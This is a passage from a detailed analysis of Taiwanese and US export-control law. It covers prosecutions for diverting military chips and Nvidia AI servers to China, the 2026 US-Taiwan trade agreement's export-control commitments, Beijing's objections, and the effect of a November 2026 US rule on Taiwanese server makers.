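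### Chips bought in a defence institute's name

The chips in the New Taipei case came from two American companies, Texas Instruments and Analog Devices. Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026) calls them "military-grade". Prosecutors describe them as high-speed chips with military uses in radar receivers, electronic surveillance and jamming equipment. They are not AI accelerators. Anyone buying the chips through a distributor must state who will use them, and the manufacturers refuse to deliver if that user is in China.

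*涉冒名中科院進口軍用晶片轉賣中港 10人獲利逾3億遭起訴* (曹, 2026), a Central News Agency report, gives the fullest account of the scheme. The lead defendant, Chen Chien-hsiung, learned while working in sales for a chip distributor that both manufacturers had approved the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, which develops weapons for Taiwan's armed forces, as an end user. From 2017, he and others allegedly named the institute on their purchase declarations and stamped them with forged seals of its departments.

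After the chips reached Taiwan, the group allegedly resold them to Hong Kong, in some cases to companies under Chinese control. The chips came from plants in the Philippines, South Korea and Singapore, but prosecutors say the defendants repackaged and labelled them "Made in Taiwan" to get them past customs and the trade agency. The defendants allegedly knew that Chinese research units would use the chips to build missiles and military radar.

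Prosecutors put the profits at more than NT$300 million, or about US$9 million. Published accounts don't give the number of chips. The charges are fraud, forgery and money laundering. Prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for Chen and one to eight years for the others. They argued that the scheme harmed Taiwan's security and might lead the US government to believe that Taiwan was deliberately helping China obtain military chips.

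### Controlled goods without an export charge

The chips are on Taiwan's list of strategic high-tech commodities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts 10 for smuggling US military-grade chips to China*, which cites the *United Daily News*. Exporting them therefore required a Taiwanese permit, whoever the buyer was. Yet 曹 lists no charges under the Foreign Trade Act.

This is probably because neither Hong Kong nor mainland China is a restricted area for such chips. Sending them there without a permit is only an administrative violation, and the ordinary maximum fine of NT$3 million is about 1% of the profits alleged in this case.

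Article 27 bans diverting imported goods to nuclear, biochemical or similar weapons, and prosecutors say these chips went to missile builders. To use the article, they would have to show what the Chinese buyers did with the chips, which is hard to establish from Taiwan. A court would also have to decide whether the article covers the particular missiles and radar involved.

The permit requirement may still have helped prosecutors indirectly. It gave the defendants a reason to disguise the chips at the port, because the trade agency would otherwise have asked about them, and false labels are useful evidence that exporters knew they were doing something wrong. B300 servers probably need no permit, so their exporters have less reason to lie to the agency.

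Prosecutors would be in the same position with AI servers if the ministry listed them without also making China a restricted area for them.

Even if the ministry took both steps, Kung's plan might not change the outcome of a case like this, because he spoke of AI servers and advanced chips. A chip that handles radar signals does not need the computing power of an AI accelerator, so it would probably fall well below any performance threshold meant for AI. A trader who sent such chips to a missile laboratory without a permit could then face a fine, while one who sent an AI server to a Chinese online shop could go to prison. The ministry could avoid this by making China, and perhaps Hong Kong, a restricted area for other militarily useful chips already on its list.

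### The Super Micro route through Taiwan

The New York case concerns far more valuable goods. On 19 March 2026 an American court unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a US citizen, co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. He is not the Nvidia manager with the same surname in the Keelung case. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, also from Taiwan, was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

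In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a press release, the U.S. Department of Justice gives prosecutors' account of the route. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as though for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of these servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, which sent them on to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a U.S. licence for this.

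Chang worked in Taiwan, and the servers also passed through it. They did not need to go there to reach Southeast Asia, but Super Micro has a large base in Taiwan, and a delivery from one of the company's own sites would not have looked unusual.

*Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) describes a "$2.5bn scheme to divert" servers. In the indictment, US$2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought from Super Micro between 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors do not say that all of it reached China. They allege that at least US$510 million worth of American-assembled servers did between late April and mid-May 2025.

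The press release gives no total number of servers, but it quotes an FBI official who refers to "hundreds". That looks low, because US$510 million would buy about a thousand eight-chip servers at roughly US$500,000 each. The real number may be higher still, since the servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, which are older or weaker than the B300 and may have cost less.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff held back shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Chang allegedly got around these checks by arranging for a "friendly" auditor, helping Company-1's executives control access to its sites, and helping to produce false leases that showed enough data-centre space for the servers. Prosecutors in Keelung also allege a false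 lease in their case.

The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of machines that had already gone to China. Super Micro's auditors inspected some of the dummies in August 2025. In December, before a US Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then moving them onto the dummies.

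Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the men had deceived the company, and its independent directors opened their own investigation.

### The charges and the state of the case

Each of the three men faced three charges in March, all for conspiracy:

| Charge | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|
| Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act | 20 years |
| Conspiring to smuggle goods from the United States | 5 years |
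| Conspiring to defraud the United States | 5 years |

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American statute on exports of commercial goods with military uses. It allows a criminal fine of up to US$1 million per violation and punishes attempts and conspiracies as severely as completed exports. American judges often impose much less than the 20-year maximum, so it is a poor guide to what anyone in this case would serve.

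Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that he is free on a US$5 million bond and that Chang was not in American custody at the time of the hearing. Sun also pleaded not guilty in April but changed his plea to guilty on 8 October (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026).

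Sun pleaded guilty to four charges, one more than in the original indictment. The additional charge is obstruction of justice, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). His plea does not prove anything against Liaw, who still denies the charges, but it makes Sun a possible witness. Published reports do not mention an agreement to testify.

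Judge Edgardo Ramos had set the trial for 2 November. Patel reports that it moved to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might help the defence. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and a company can receive one without being a suspect.

The case grew again on 8 December, when the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of a Chinese electronics executive. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that the executive allegedly conspired with other businessmen to divert Nvidia servers to China for Megaspeed, the data-centre business whose affiliates Washington had blacklisted two weeks earlier. International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026) identifies the executive as Shuwei Shao and describes the indictment as an expansion of the Super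 Micro case.

### What each set of prosecutors has to prove

The New York charges are for the unlicensed export itself, while the New Taipei charges are for how the defendants obtained the chips and handled the money. If the seller had asked no questions, prosecutors in New Taipei, like those in Keelung, might have had no crime to charge. If Liaw had told Super Micro the truth and the company had agreed to the sales, the export would still have been illegal under American law, and Super Micro could have been a defendant too.

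To prove fraud, the New Taipei prosecutors must show that the defendants deceived the sellers into handing over the chips. The forged seals are strong evidence of that. The defence could argue that the sellers received the full price and lost nothing, much as the Keelung defendants could answer the breach of trust charge. Prosecutors could reply that the sellers would not have sold the chips had they known who the buyer was. Prosecutors can win a fraud conviction without proving where the chips ended up, though the destination matters a great deal to the sentence they requested.

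To prove the export charge in New York, prosecutors must show that the defendants agreed to break the licensing rules and did so wilfully, which in American law generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors can easily use government records to show that there was no licence. Liaw's knowledge is more likely to be disputed, since he could say he believed Company-1 was the real customer. Prosecutors say they have encrypted messages in which the defendants discussed delivery locations in China. The charge of defrauding the United States covers deceit that obstructs the government's work, so the dummy servers shown to Commerce Department inspectors are relevant to it.

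Possible sentences in Taiwan and the United States differ less than the two countries' export laws do. The American maximum of twenty years is four times the five years allowed under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, but prosecutors requested ten years for Chen. Fraud carries up to five years in Taiwan, or seven if three or more people commit it together. Since 2024, money laundering has carried up to ten years when the sum is at least NT$100 million, and judges can combine the sentences for separate crimes. Kung's plan would therefore not raise the possible sentence in a case with forged papers and large profits.

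### What American prosecutors can do

A server subject to US export rules remains subject to them after it leaves Taiwan, and sending it from Southeast Asia to China without a licence is a separate violation. US prosecutors can therefore charge people who joined the scheme at any stage, including a broker who has never been to Taiwan. By contrast, Taiwan's courts generally could not try someone for reselling the servers abroad.

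The conspiracy charges also let American prosecutors act before any goods arrive. In the Keelung case, customs stopped 56 servers. An agreement to send them to China could be a crime under American law if the defendants knew the rules, even though Taiwan's planned offence might not cover those servers.

Companies also risk larger fines in the United States. In a separate Texas case over Nvidia chips, the U.S. Department of Justice said that a company called Hao Global could be fined up to twice its gross gain from the offence, while a Taiwanese court can raise a fine only up to the amount gained. Hao Global's owner, Hsu, faced up to ten years in prison. The department's *Criminal Complaint* against a man called Yuan cites the Export Control Reform Act, under which he faced up to 20 years for conspiracy.

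American prosecutors can also bring charges over past shipments, which Taiwan's planned offence cannot cover. They can do so in the Super Micro case because the US licence requirement was already in force when the alleged shipments took place in 2024 and 2025.

### Why Taiwan would still need its own offence

U.S. federal rules do not allow a trial to begin without the defendant, so the case against Steven Chang cannot go to trial until he is in custody or gives himself up. Prosecutors could bring Liaw and Sun to court quickly because both were in California on the day the indictment became public.

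If Chang is in Taiwan, the United States has no straightforward way to get custody of him because the two sides have no extradition treaty. Taiwan's Extradition Act also bars the government from handing over its own citizens and requires the conduct to be a crime in both places. Agence France-Presse reported after the Keelung indictment that Taiwanese prosecutors did not regard breaking the American chip restrictions as a criminal offence in Taiwan (The Korea Times, 2026).

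Kung's plan would remove only the last of these obstacles. Taiwan would still not extradite a citizen, but its own prosecutors could bring an export charge. For now they would have to rely on offences such as forgery and breach of trust, which might fit some of what Chang allegedly did, including the false leases.

The American indictment still affects someone who stays in Taiwan. Chang risks arrest if he travels to a country that extradites to the United States, and he would find it hard to work for any company that does business in the United States. Such an indictment would affect a local trader less if he sells to Chinese customers and never travels abroad.

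Gathering evidence is another difficulty, since FBI agents have no power to search premises or compel testimony in Taiwan. A 2002 agreement between the two sides' representative offices lets them request documents, testimony and searches from each other, but American investigators depend on Taiwanese officials to carry out their requests. In its press release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York thanks the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which handles such requests to foreign governments, but does not mention Taiwan in that connection.

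In the Super Micro case, much of the evidence was outside Taiwan. The manufacturer is American, the payments passed through New York banks, and the cameras that recorded Sun were at a warehouse rented by Company-1. American prosecutors would have much less evidence if a Taiwanese trader bought servers from a local distributor, took payment through a bank in Hong Kong and shipped the servers directly to Shanghai. Taiwanese investigators could search the trader's office the same day if they suspected a crime under Taiwanese law and a judge approved the search.

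Relying on American prosecutions would also let the US government decide which shipments from Taiwan lead to prison sentences. It might reasonably prioritise a scheme worth billions of dollars over one involving 74 servers. It can also change what needs a licence, or grant licences more freely, for reasons unrelated to Taiwan's security. If it did, Taiwan could still require its own permits and prosecute people who exported without them.

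For future shipments on the Super Micro route, the planned offence could apply to a manager in Taiwan who sent servers to Southeast Asia intending them for China. To prove that intent, Taiwanese prosecutors might need messages and warehouse records from Southeast Asia, where they have no power to search, just as the FBI has none in Taiwan.

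## The 2026 trade agreement with the United States and Beijing's objections

Kung attributed his plan to commitments in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Taiwan and the United States signed on 12 February 2026. The agreement requires Taiwan to align its export controls with American ones and be able to prosecute people who break them. It sets no penalties or deadline and does not list the goods to control. The agreement had not taken effect by early December, so these commitments did not yet bind Taiwan. China's government condemned the reported plan in June. Chinese rules introduced in April could expose Taiwanese companies, and their staff in China, to retaliation for complying with such controls.

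### What Taiwan agreed to do

Because the United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) signed the agreement on their behalf. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) announced the signing in *Ambassador Greer Oversees Signing of U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* and published the agreement's full text.

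USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* opens with tariffs and US manufacturing. Ching-Fu Lin, the law professor who spoke at the November hearing, paid more attention to security. In an article for The Diplomat, *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*, Lin called the agreement "far more consequential than a mere trade deal".

The commitments on export controls are in Article 5.2:

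| Paragraph | What Taiwan must do | What Kung's plan would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Align with US export controls in force and ensure that nobody undermines them | AI servers and advanced chips, if Taiwan's definitions match |
| 2 | Issue new rules against diversion of advanced chips, related equipment, machine tools, advanced computing items and other critical technologies to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | AI servers and advanced chips going to China |
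| 3 | Align its rules with US ones, particularly the Foreign Direct Product Rule | Exports from Taiwan only |
| 4 | Set up effective administrative and criminal enforcement against export control and smuggling violations | Criminal liability for the listed AI hardware |
| 5 | Begin legal reforms to control unlisted goods on wider security grounds, and to control intangible technology | Nothing |
| 6 | Cooperate and consult with Washington on restricting business with organisations on US blacklists | Nothing |

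Paragraph 1 also forbids "backfilling", which means selling customers what American rules prevent other suppliers from selling them.

Paragraph 5 would probably require the largest changes to Taiwanese law. Taiwan now controls unlisted goods mainly when the buyer is on the entity list or might use them to make weapons. The agreement calls for similar controls on other security grounds, which could let Taiwan stop an unlisted chip from going to a Chinese surveillance project. Intangible technology includes chip designs that an engineer sends by email.

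Article 5.3 requires Taiwan to review inbound and outbound investment for national security risks and to cooperate with the United States on investment security. Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) points out that Taiwan already had investment screening and export controls, and that the agreement goes further. Without screening, a Chinese investor could buy a Taiwanese distributor and order AI servers through it. Screening would not have caught Flying Tiger, which allegedly used a company in Japan.

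### How binding the wording is

Most of Taiwan's commitments in these articles use the word "shall", which creates a legal duty once an agreement is in force. The United States made weaker commitments. It "will take into account" Taiwan's security measures when considering tariff exceptions, and "may" consider Taiwan's cooperation when administering its own export controls.

Article 5.2 has no deadline, so Taiwan could take a year over its list of AI hardware and not be late, though Washington could still argue that it had not complied. Other parts of the agreement do have deadlines. For example, Taiwan must accept American approvals of medical devices within six months of the agreement taking effect and change its trade union laws within five years.

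The agreement does not create a court or arbitration panel to settle such an argument. Under Article 7.4, a side that believes the other has broken a commitment may act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". The same article leaves both sides free to impose additional tariffs for reasons including economic and national security. Either side can also end the agreement with six months' notice. In practice, Taiwan's main risk in moving slowly would be a higher tariff.

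### Tariffs and the legislature

The agreement limits the combined US duty on most Taiwanese goods to 15%, or to the normal duty if that is higher. Importers would therefore pay an extra 10% on a product with a normal duty of 5%.

Eight days after the signing, the US Supreme Court ruled that the president had exceeded his authority by using emergency powers to impose the underlying tariffs, according to Taiwan's central bank (中央銀行, 2026). Washington has since been replacing them with tariffs under other laws. Since 24 July, Taiwanese goods have faced an additional 10% tariff unless their normal duty is already at least that high (フォーカス台湾, *米国が新関税発動 台湾には10％適用 MFN税率には上乗せなし＝行政院副院長*, 2026). On 25 November, after an investigation into industrial overcapacity, US officials recommended returning to the 15% formula.

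Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said on 26 November that the government would send the legislature the agreement, together with an investment memorandum signed in January, once Washington had confirmed the 15% terms. The United States was not due to finish that process until early 2027, the Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported. The two sides will not need to sign the agreement again, according to 三立新聞網's *美國301關稅是什麼？*.

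The ruling Democratic Progressive Party will need opposition votes to approve the agreement. In late November the two main opposition parties, the Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party, urged the government to handle the American investigation carefully, while ruling-party legislators were optimistic because the 15% rate was already in the agreement. *在野籲謹慎應對美301調查報告 政院：有新進度將說明* (應, 2026) describes a dispute about tariffs, so it gives little indication of how the opposition would vote on chip controls. In June, academics warned that if the legislature rejected the agreement, Washington could raise tariffs under a law that sets no maximum rate (廖, 2026, *國會若否決台美協議恐遭美加稅 學者示警：301稅率無上限*).

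In the United States, agreements between the two representative offices go to Congress and have full legal force under the Taiwan Relations Act, according to a federal notice reproduced by Justia (2013). Under Article 7.5, however, this agreement takes effect only on the day after the second side notifies the other that it has completed its internal procedures, and Taiwan cannot give that notice until its legislature has acted.

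Taiwan nevertheless has good reasons to act before then. According to DigiTimes, 76% of Taiwan's exports to the United States fall under Section 232, the US national security tariff law, and Taiwan has negotiated duty-free quotas under it. The clause on tariff exceptions lets US officials consider Taiwan's security record when granting such favourable treatment. Premier Cho Jung-tai said in June that the government was using every channel to get Washington to honour the agreed terms as it switched to new tariff laws (中央社's *美301調查 卓榮泰：努力確保依ART對台做有利判斷* (2026)). New chip controls would help Taiwan argue for those terms.

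### Whether the agreement requires Kung's plan

Article 5.2 requires criminal enforcement but does not specify a crime or sentence, so Taiwan is not obliged to choose a five-year maximum. Paragraph 2 names advanced chips and computing items, and paragraph 4 requires "effective" enforcement. Taiwan already prosecutes some export control violations, as it did in the GIGAIPC case, but this would be weak evidence of effective enforcement for AI hardware, because under present law prosecutors cannot charge anyone with exporting an AI server to China.

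Paragraph 2 calls for "additional regulatory measures" but leaves their form to Taiwan, so the agreement does not require a controlled-goods list as such. A duty to check customers or report large domestic sales of AI servers might qualify. But Taiwan must align with US controls that define chips by performance. It could hardly do so without a technical definition of its own, so a list is the obvious way to comply.

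Kung's explanation is therefore fair, but it leaves out how much choice Taiwan has. The government sets the thresholds, decides how to treat Hong Kong and chooses which permits to grant. It could also have waited for the legislature to approve the agreement.

The plan goes beyond the wording of paragraph 2, which concerns "diversions". Without a permit, it would be a crime for a company to sell a server to a Chinese university even if the sale were open and the papers honest, which is not diversion in the usual sense. The duty in paragraph 1 to align with US controls supports this wider scope, because those controls also cover open sales.

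In other respects, Kung's plan covers much less than the agreement. He did not mention machine tools, which Taiwan exports in large numbers, or intangible technology. The bill before the legislature would not cover these either, since it reportedly concerns chips, wafer materials, components and manufacturing equipment. PTS reported that the November hearing on the bill was partly a response to the agreement.

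### Aligning with the Foreign Direct Product Rule

The ministry's plan to align Taiwanese regulations with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule, which Chuang reported in November, follows the wording of paragraph 3. The agreement does not define alignment, and the ministry has not explained what it means. Taiwan could align its regulations in several ways, with very different legal consequences.

The simplest option would be for Taiwan to control the same goods as the United States. The ministry could copy the US performance thresholds into its notice under Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act and make China a restricted area for everything above them. This would be the same as Kung's plan, but with the US thresholds. Prosecutors would not need to show that a server contained American technology or came from a plant with American equipment, because Taiwan can control any goods that leave its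 ports.

Taiwan could also require exporters to show an American licence before it issues a permit. That would prevent Taipei from approving a sale that Washington had forbidden, and it would save the trade agency some work. But a rejected exporter might argue in an administrative court that the agency had handed its decision to a foreign government. The agency would be safer treating the American licence as one piece of evidence and giving its own reasons.

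A Taiwanese version of the rule itself would be far more ambitious, because it would apply to a server that a company builds in Mexico with Taiwanese technology and ships to China without sending it through Taiwan. The permit requirement in the Foreign Trade Act covers only exports from Taiwan and goods in transit through it, so the ministry would probably need new legislation. The people responsible would also be hard to prosecute, because Taiwan's courts generally cannot try export offences committed wholly abroad.

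Washington can enforce its rule abroad because few large technology companies can do without American customers, banks or software. Taiwan has less influence over foreign companies, although it could threaten to withhold future permits for chips. A Taiwanese version of the rule would add little for most shipments to China, since the American rule already applies to the same servers. It would be more practical for Taiwan to meet paragraph 3 by controlling the same goods as Washington.

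American controls also change after Taiwan aligns with them. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips, DigiTimes reported. A Chinese company can rent time on a server in another country to use a B300 without importing it. If Taiwan must match US controls "in force", it will have to decide whether to restrict such rentals in its own data centres. Kung spoke only of shipping hardware to China, so his plan would not cover a customer in Shanghai logging in to a server in Taipei.

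### Beijing's objection

The Taiwan Affairs Office, the Chinese government body that handles relations with Taiwan, responded to the plan on 17 June 2026, the day Kung discussed it in the legislature. At a briefing, its spokesperson, Chen Binhua, answered a question about reports that Taiwan might criminalise unauthorised AI chip exports to China. Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports to mainland* gives Beijing's account of the briefing.

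Chen said that the reports, if true, would show the ruling party "recklessly pushing for economic decoupling" to win American support for independence, and accused it of abusing judicial measures to disrupt supply chains across the Taiwan Strait. Chen argued that the controls would violate market principles, leave Taiwan's chip industry less room to grow and speed up the loss of its main advantages. Chen added that China was making its own breakthroughs in chips and AI, and that Taiwanese businesses were welcome to invest there.

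The economic argument depends on which products the list covers. Controls limited to AI servers and the strongest accelerators would stop very little lawful trade, because American rules already block nearly all sales of these products to China. Controls on ordinary chips would do serious damage, because chips and electronic parts dominate Taiwan's sales to China, though 商傳媒 reports that Taiwan's exports have been shifting towards the United States. Chen's appeal to market principles is weaker, since Beijing has been restricting imports of Nvidia chips that Washington had licensed.

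Taipei presents the policy as protection for its companies. After the signing, the Ministry of Economic Affairs said it would help businesses follow the rules and avoid international sanctions, according to *U.S., Taiwan sign reciprocal trade pact, bolstering bilateral strategic economic ties*, an article by the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO. The cabinet said the agreement would build a "high-tech strategic partnership" based on innovation, resilient supply chains and economic security, Focus Taiwan reported. Both the ministry and the cabinet treat access to American technology and customers as more valuable to Taiwan than the sales it would give up, though neither statement is a direct reply to Chen.

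Coverage of Kung's October interview includes no response from the Taiwan Affairs Office. That month, Beijing sanctioned a firm owned by the family of Puma Shen, a ruling-party politician, and Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council called the sanctions election interference, according to a Focus Taiwan headline. The headline does not connect the sanctions with chips. They were not a response to the interview, because the council's complaint appeared on 14 October, two days before Bloomberg published Kung's remarks.

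An earlier Chinese measure may not have been retaliation either. In July 2025, a month after Taiwan blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, China banned exports of goods with military uses to eight Taiwanese organisations, most of them in defence-related industries. Beijing accused them of working with supporters of independence. The timing suggests a possible connection with the blacklist, but Beijing did not cite it. The ban does show that China can restrict supplies to particular Taiwanese companies.

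### China's rules against foreign sanctions

A Taiwanese company with business in China may have to choose between breaking Taiwanese law and breaking Chinese law. Since 2021, China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law has forbidden organisations and individuals to carry out discriminatory measures that foreign countries impose on Chinese citizens or companies. Citizens or companies that suffer losses as a result can sue in Chinese courts.

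In April 2026 China added rules that apply beyond its borders. Wu Chia-hsun, an economist at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, told a university seminar that the rules give Beijing legal means to retaliate against countries that block its access to key products, according to a summary in 商傳媒. Wu warned that Taiwanese engineers based in places such as Shanghai could face a greater risk of enforcement action or being unable to leave China. Wu's colleague Liu Meng-chun told the seminar that compliance with rival security rules was replacing tariffs as the main condition for entering a market.

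A Taiwanese server maker's Shanghai office might receive an order from a Chinese internet company. Once Kung's plan takes effect, sending the servers from Taiwan without a permit would be a crime. If the server maker refuses the order and cites export controls, the customer could accuse it of carrying out a foreign restriction and seek damages in a Chinese court. The head office in Taipei would make the decision, but the Shanghai staff would be the ones exposed to action by the Chinese authorities.

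Any of those employees who arranged an illegal shipment from Taiwan while working in Shanghai, for example, could still face charges in Taiwan, because part of the crime would have taken place there. An employee who refused the sale for fear of prison in Taiwan would risk an exit ban in China.

Beijing might have trouble applying these rules to a purely Taiwanese export control, because the 2021 law concerns measures by foreign countries and Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. Chinese officials could instead argue that a Taiwanese company was helping to enforce American restrictions. Article 5.2, which obliges Taiwan to align with US rules, would support that argument, as would Kung's remark that some measures will correspond to American ones. Taipei could weaken the argument by justifying each control on the basis of Taiwan's own security.

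Taiwanese firms have faced this conflict since they had to start following American chip rules in 2022, and a seller can often decline an order by saying that stock is short. The summary of Wu's talk describes risks but gives no example of China punishing an engineer for obeying export controls. Kung's plan would still put staff in a harder position. A sales manager who never leaves Asia may think prosecution under American rules is unlikely, but few Taiwanese employees in Shanghai could ignore the threat of arrest on their next trip home.

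### Depending on American policy

The strongest practical reason for Taiwan to follow US export controls is that Taiwanese companies already have to, and matching definitions would spare them a second set of tests. Taiwanese prosecutors could also act on shipments that US investigators discover but cannot pursue in Taiwan. While the tariff terms remain unsettled, Taipei also has an interest in appearing cooperative.

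Taiwan's leaders had nonetheless expressed discomfort about restricting an industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world, according to Bloomberg's first report on the plan (The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026)). One difficulty is that US policy changes, as it did on Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. If Taiwan had tied its controls closely to American ones, it would have had to defend each change as a matter of its own security.

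The trade truce between the United States and China is due to expire on 10 January 2027, and arrangements on critical minerals expire on 27 January, 商傳媒 reported. Taiwan is not a party to the negotiations, in which Washington could offer China easier access to chips in return for minerals. If the talks fail, Washington could tighten its export rules.

Washington now refuses by default to let H200 servers go directly from Taiwan to approved Chinese buyers. If it began allowing these shipments, and Taiwan had copied the main US threshold, the exporter would still need a Taiwanese permit. Shipping the servers with only the American licence would be legal in the United States but a crime in Taiwan.

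If the trade agency then approved every sale that Washington had licensed, Taiwan's control would add no protection just when American protection had weakened. If it refused sales, Taiwanese exporters would lose orders, perhaps to their own plants in other countries. The US government, which earns money from the H200 trade through its import duty, might not welcome a Taiwanese veto either.

The agreement probably allows Taiwan to set stricter export controls than the United States. Its ban on backfilling and undermining US controls is aimed at sales that Washington forbids, and refusing to sell neither backfills nor undermines those controls. A US official could reply that "align" means Taiwan's rules must be no stricter than American rules, as well as no looser. Because no tribunal would interpret the word, the outcome would depend on how much pressure Washington chose to apply.

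Taiwan can limit its dependence by having the ministry write the threshold numbers into its own notice and review them whenever Washington changes its rules. If the notice instead referred to US thresholds as they change, an American agency could widen or narrow a Taiwanese crime by revising them. In the GIGAIPC case, the High Court accepted a list that the ministry controlled, and did not consider one controlled by a foreign government.

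If Taiwan later relaxed its export controls, the change might not help people who had already broken them. Taiwan's constitutional court held in 1963 that when the government changes its list of contraband goods, people who smuggled goods before the change can still be punished under the old list. If courts applied the same reasoning to export controls, a trader who sent H200 servers to China without a permit could still go to prison after Taiwan had removed the servers from its control list.

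## Nvidia's shipment review and the cost to Taiwan's server makers

In November and December 2026, Taiwanese server makers held back orders and turned away small buyers, and one tried to trace a machine it had sold a year earlier. They were responding to a new American rule and Nvidia's own checks, not to Taiwan's plan, which had not taken effect. Nvidia disclosed on 4 December that it was re-evaluating some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan. Two days later, Taiwanese media relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia had asked server makers there to pause deliveries.

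### The American rule of 19 November

Since 19 November, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Stan correctly treated the rule as in force, while 商傳媒 called it a draft. The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an "interim final rule", which took effect on publication, but the agency is still collecting comments and may revise it. Comments close on 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

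Reports also differ on whom the rule covers, partly because it has several parts:

| Part | What it covers | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations | Advanced AI chips and servers going to the five countries | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter reports the sale |
| Remote access | Chips and servers for data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops |
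| Chip production | Advanced chips that factories make or package for outside designers, which the factories must presume to be restricted AI chips | Fewer ways than before to overcome the presumption if the designer is in a country that needs a licence |

商傳媒 described only the third part, which matters to TSMC. Server makers are more concerned with the other two.

The rule covers servers from Taiwanese factories as well as American ones. Morrison Foerster points out that the agency kept a worldwide version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced computing, whereas the November 2024 text depended on what the exporter knew about the destination or buyer. A Taiwanese company that sends B300 servers to an ordinary Malaysian business therefore needs an American licence even if nothing suggests a link with China.

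The remote access limit is a combined total processing performance of 12 million. An eight-chip B300 server scores about 432,000, so a data centre reaches the limit when it rents 28 of them to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

### Deliveries to Southeast Asia

Within days, at least two of Nvidia's server partners paused shipments to Southeast Asia, and one of them also stopped taking orders from new customers there, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in 品傳媒's *黃仁勳風暴燒到東南亞！美晶片出口新規11/19上路 台系伺服器廠暫停出貨、三件事要注意* (2026). Taiwan's *Economic Daily News* found that manufacturers were checking customers and delivery sites more closely and that some were refusing small buyers they did not know.

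On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. A complete halt would go further than the law, which allows licensed sales and exempts American companies.

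Among Taiwanese manufacturers, Gigabyte has said the most about the effect on its business. 商傳媒 reported that the company held back some Southeast Asian orders while waiting for licences, and that the region accounts for 20–25% of its server business. That share is the most Gigabyte could lose there, and the orders it has said it delayed amount to much less. Gigabyte said demand had not weakened. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron were still assessing how the rule would affect their supply chains and delivery times.

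At a briefing on 30 November, Gigabyte said it would help customers apply for US licences and ship only after approval. Because its newer servers use standard modules, it can redirect stock to customers who already have licences. Newtalk reported that the company kept its forecast of strong growth in 2027. Gigabyte had reason to reassure investors, but its plan is plausible while AI servers are in demand. Cloud providers account for about 80% of its revenue.

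Delay is still expensive. At roughly US$500,000 each, 100 finished B300 servers in a warehouse tie up about US$50 million of a manufacturer's money. If it borrowed that money at 5% a year, each month of waiting would cost about US$200,000 in interest. A smaller company might struggle to borrow that much.

### A Gigabyte rack in Shanghai

Gigabyte held the briefing because Bloomberg had reported that two Chinese companies installed racks of advanced Nvidia servers in a Shanghai data centre and used them as security for loans from local lenders. One rack was a GB300 NVL72, a cabinet-sized system with 72 B300-generation chips. Reporters looked up its serial number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had assembled it.

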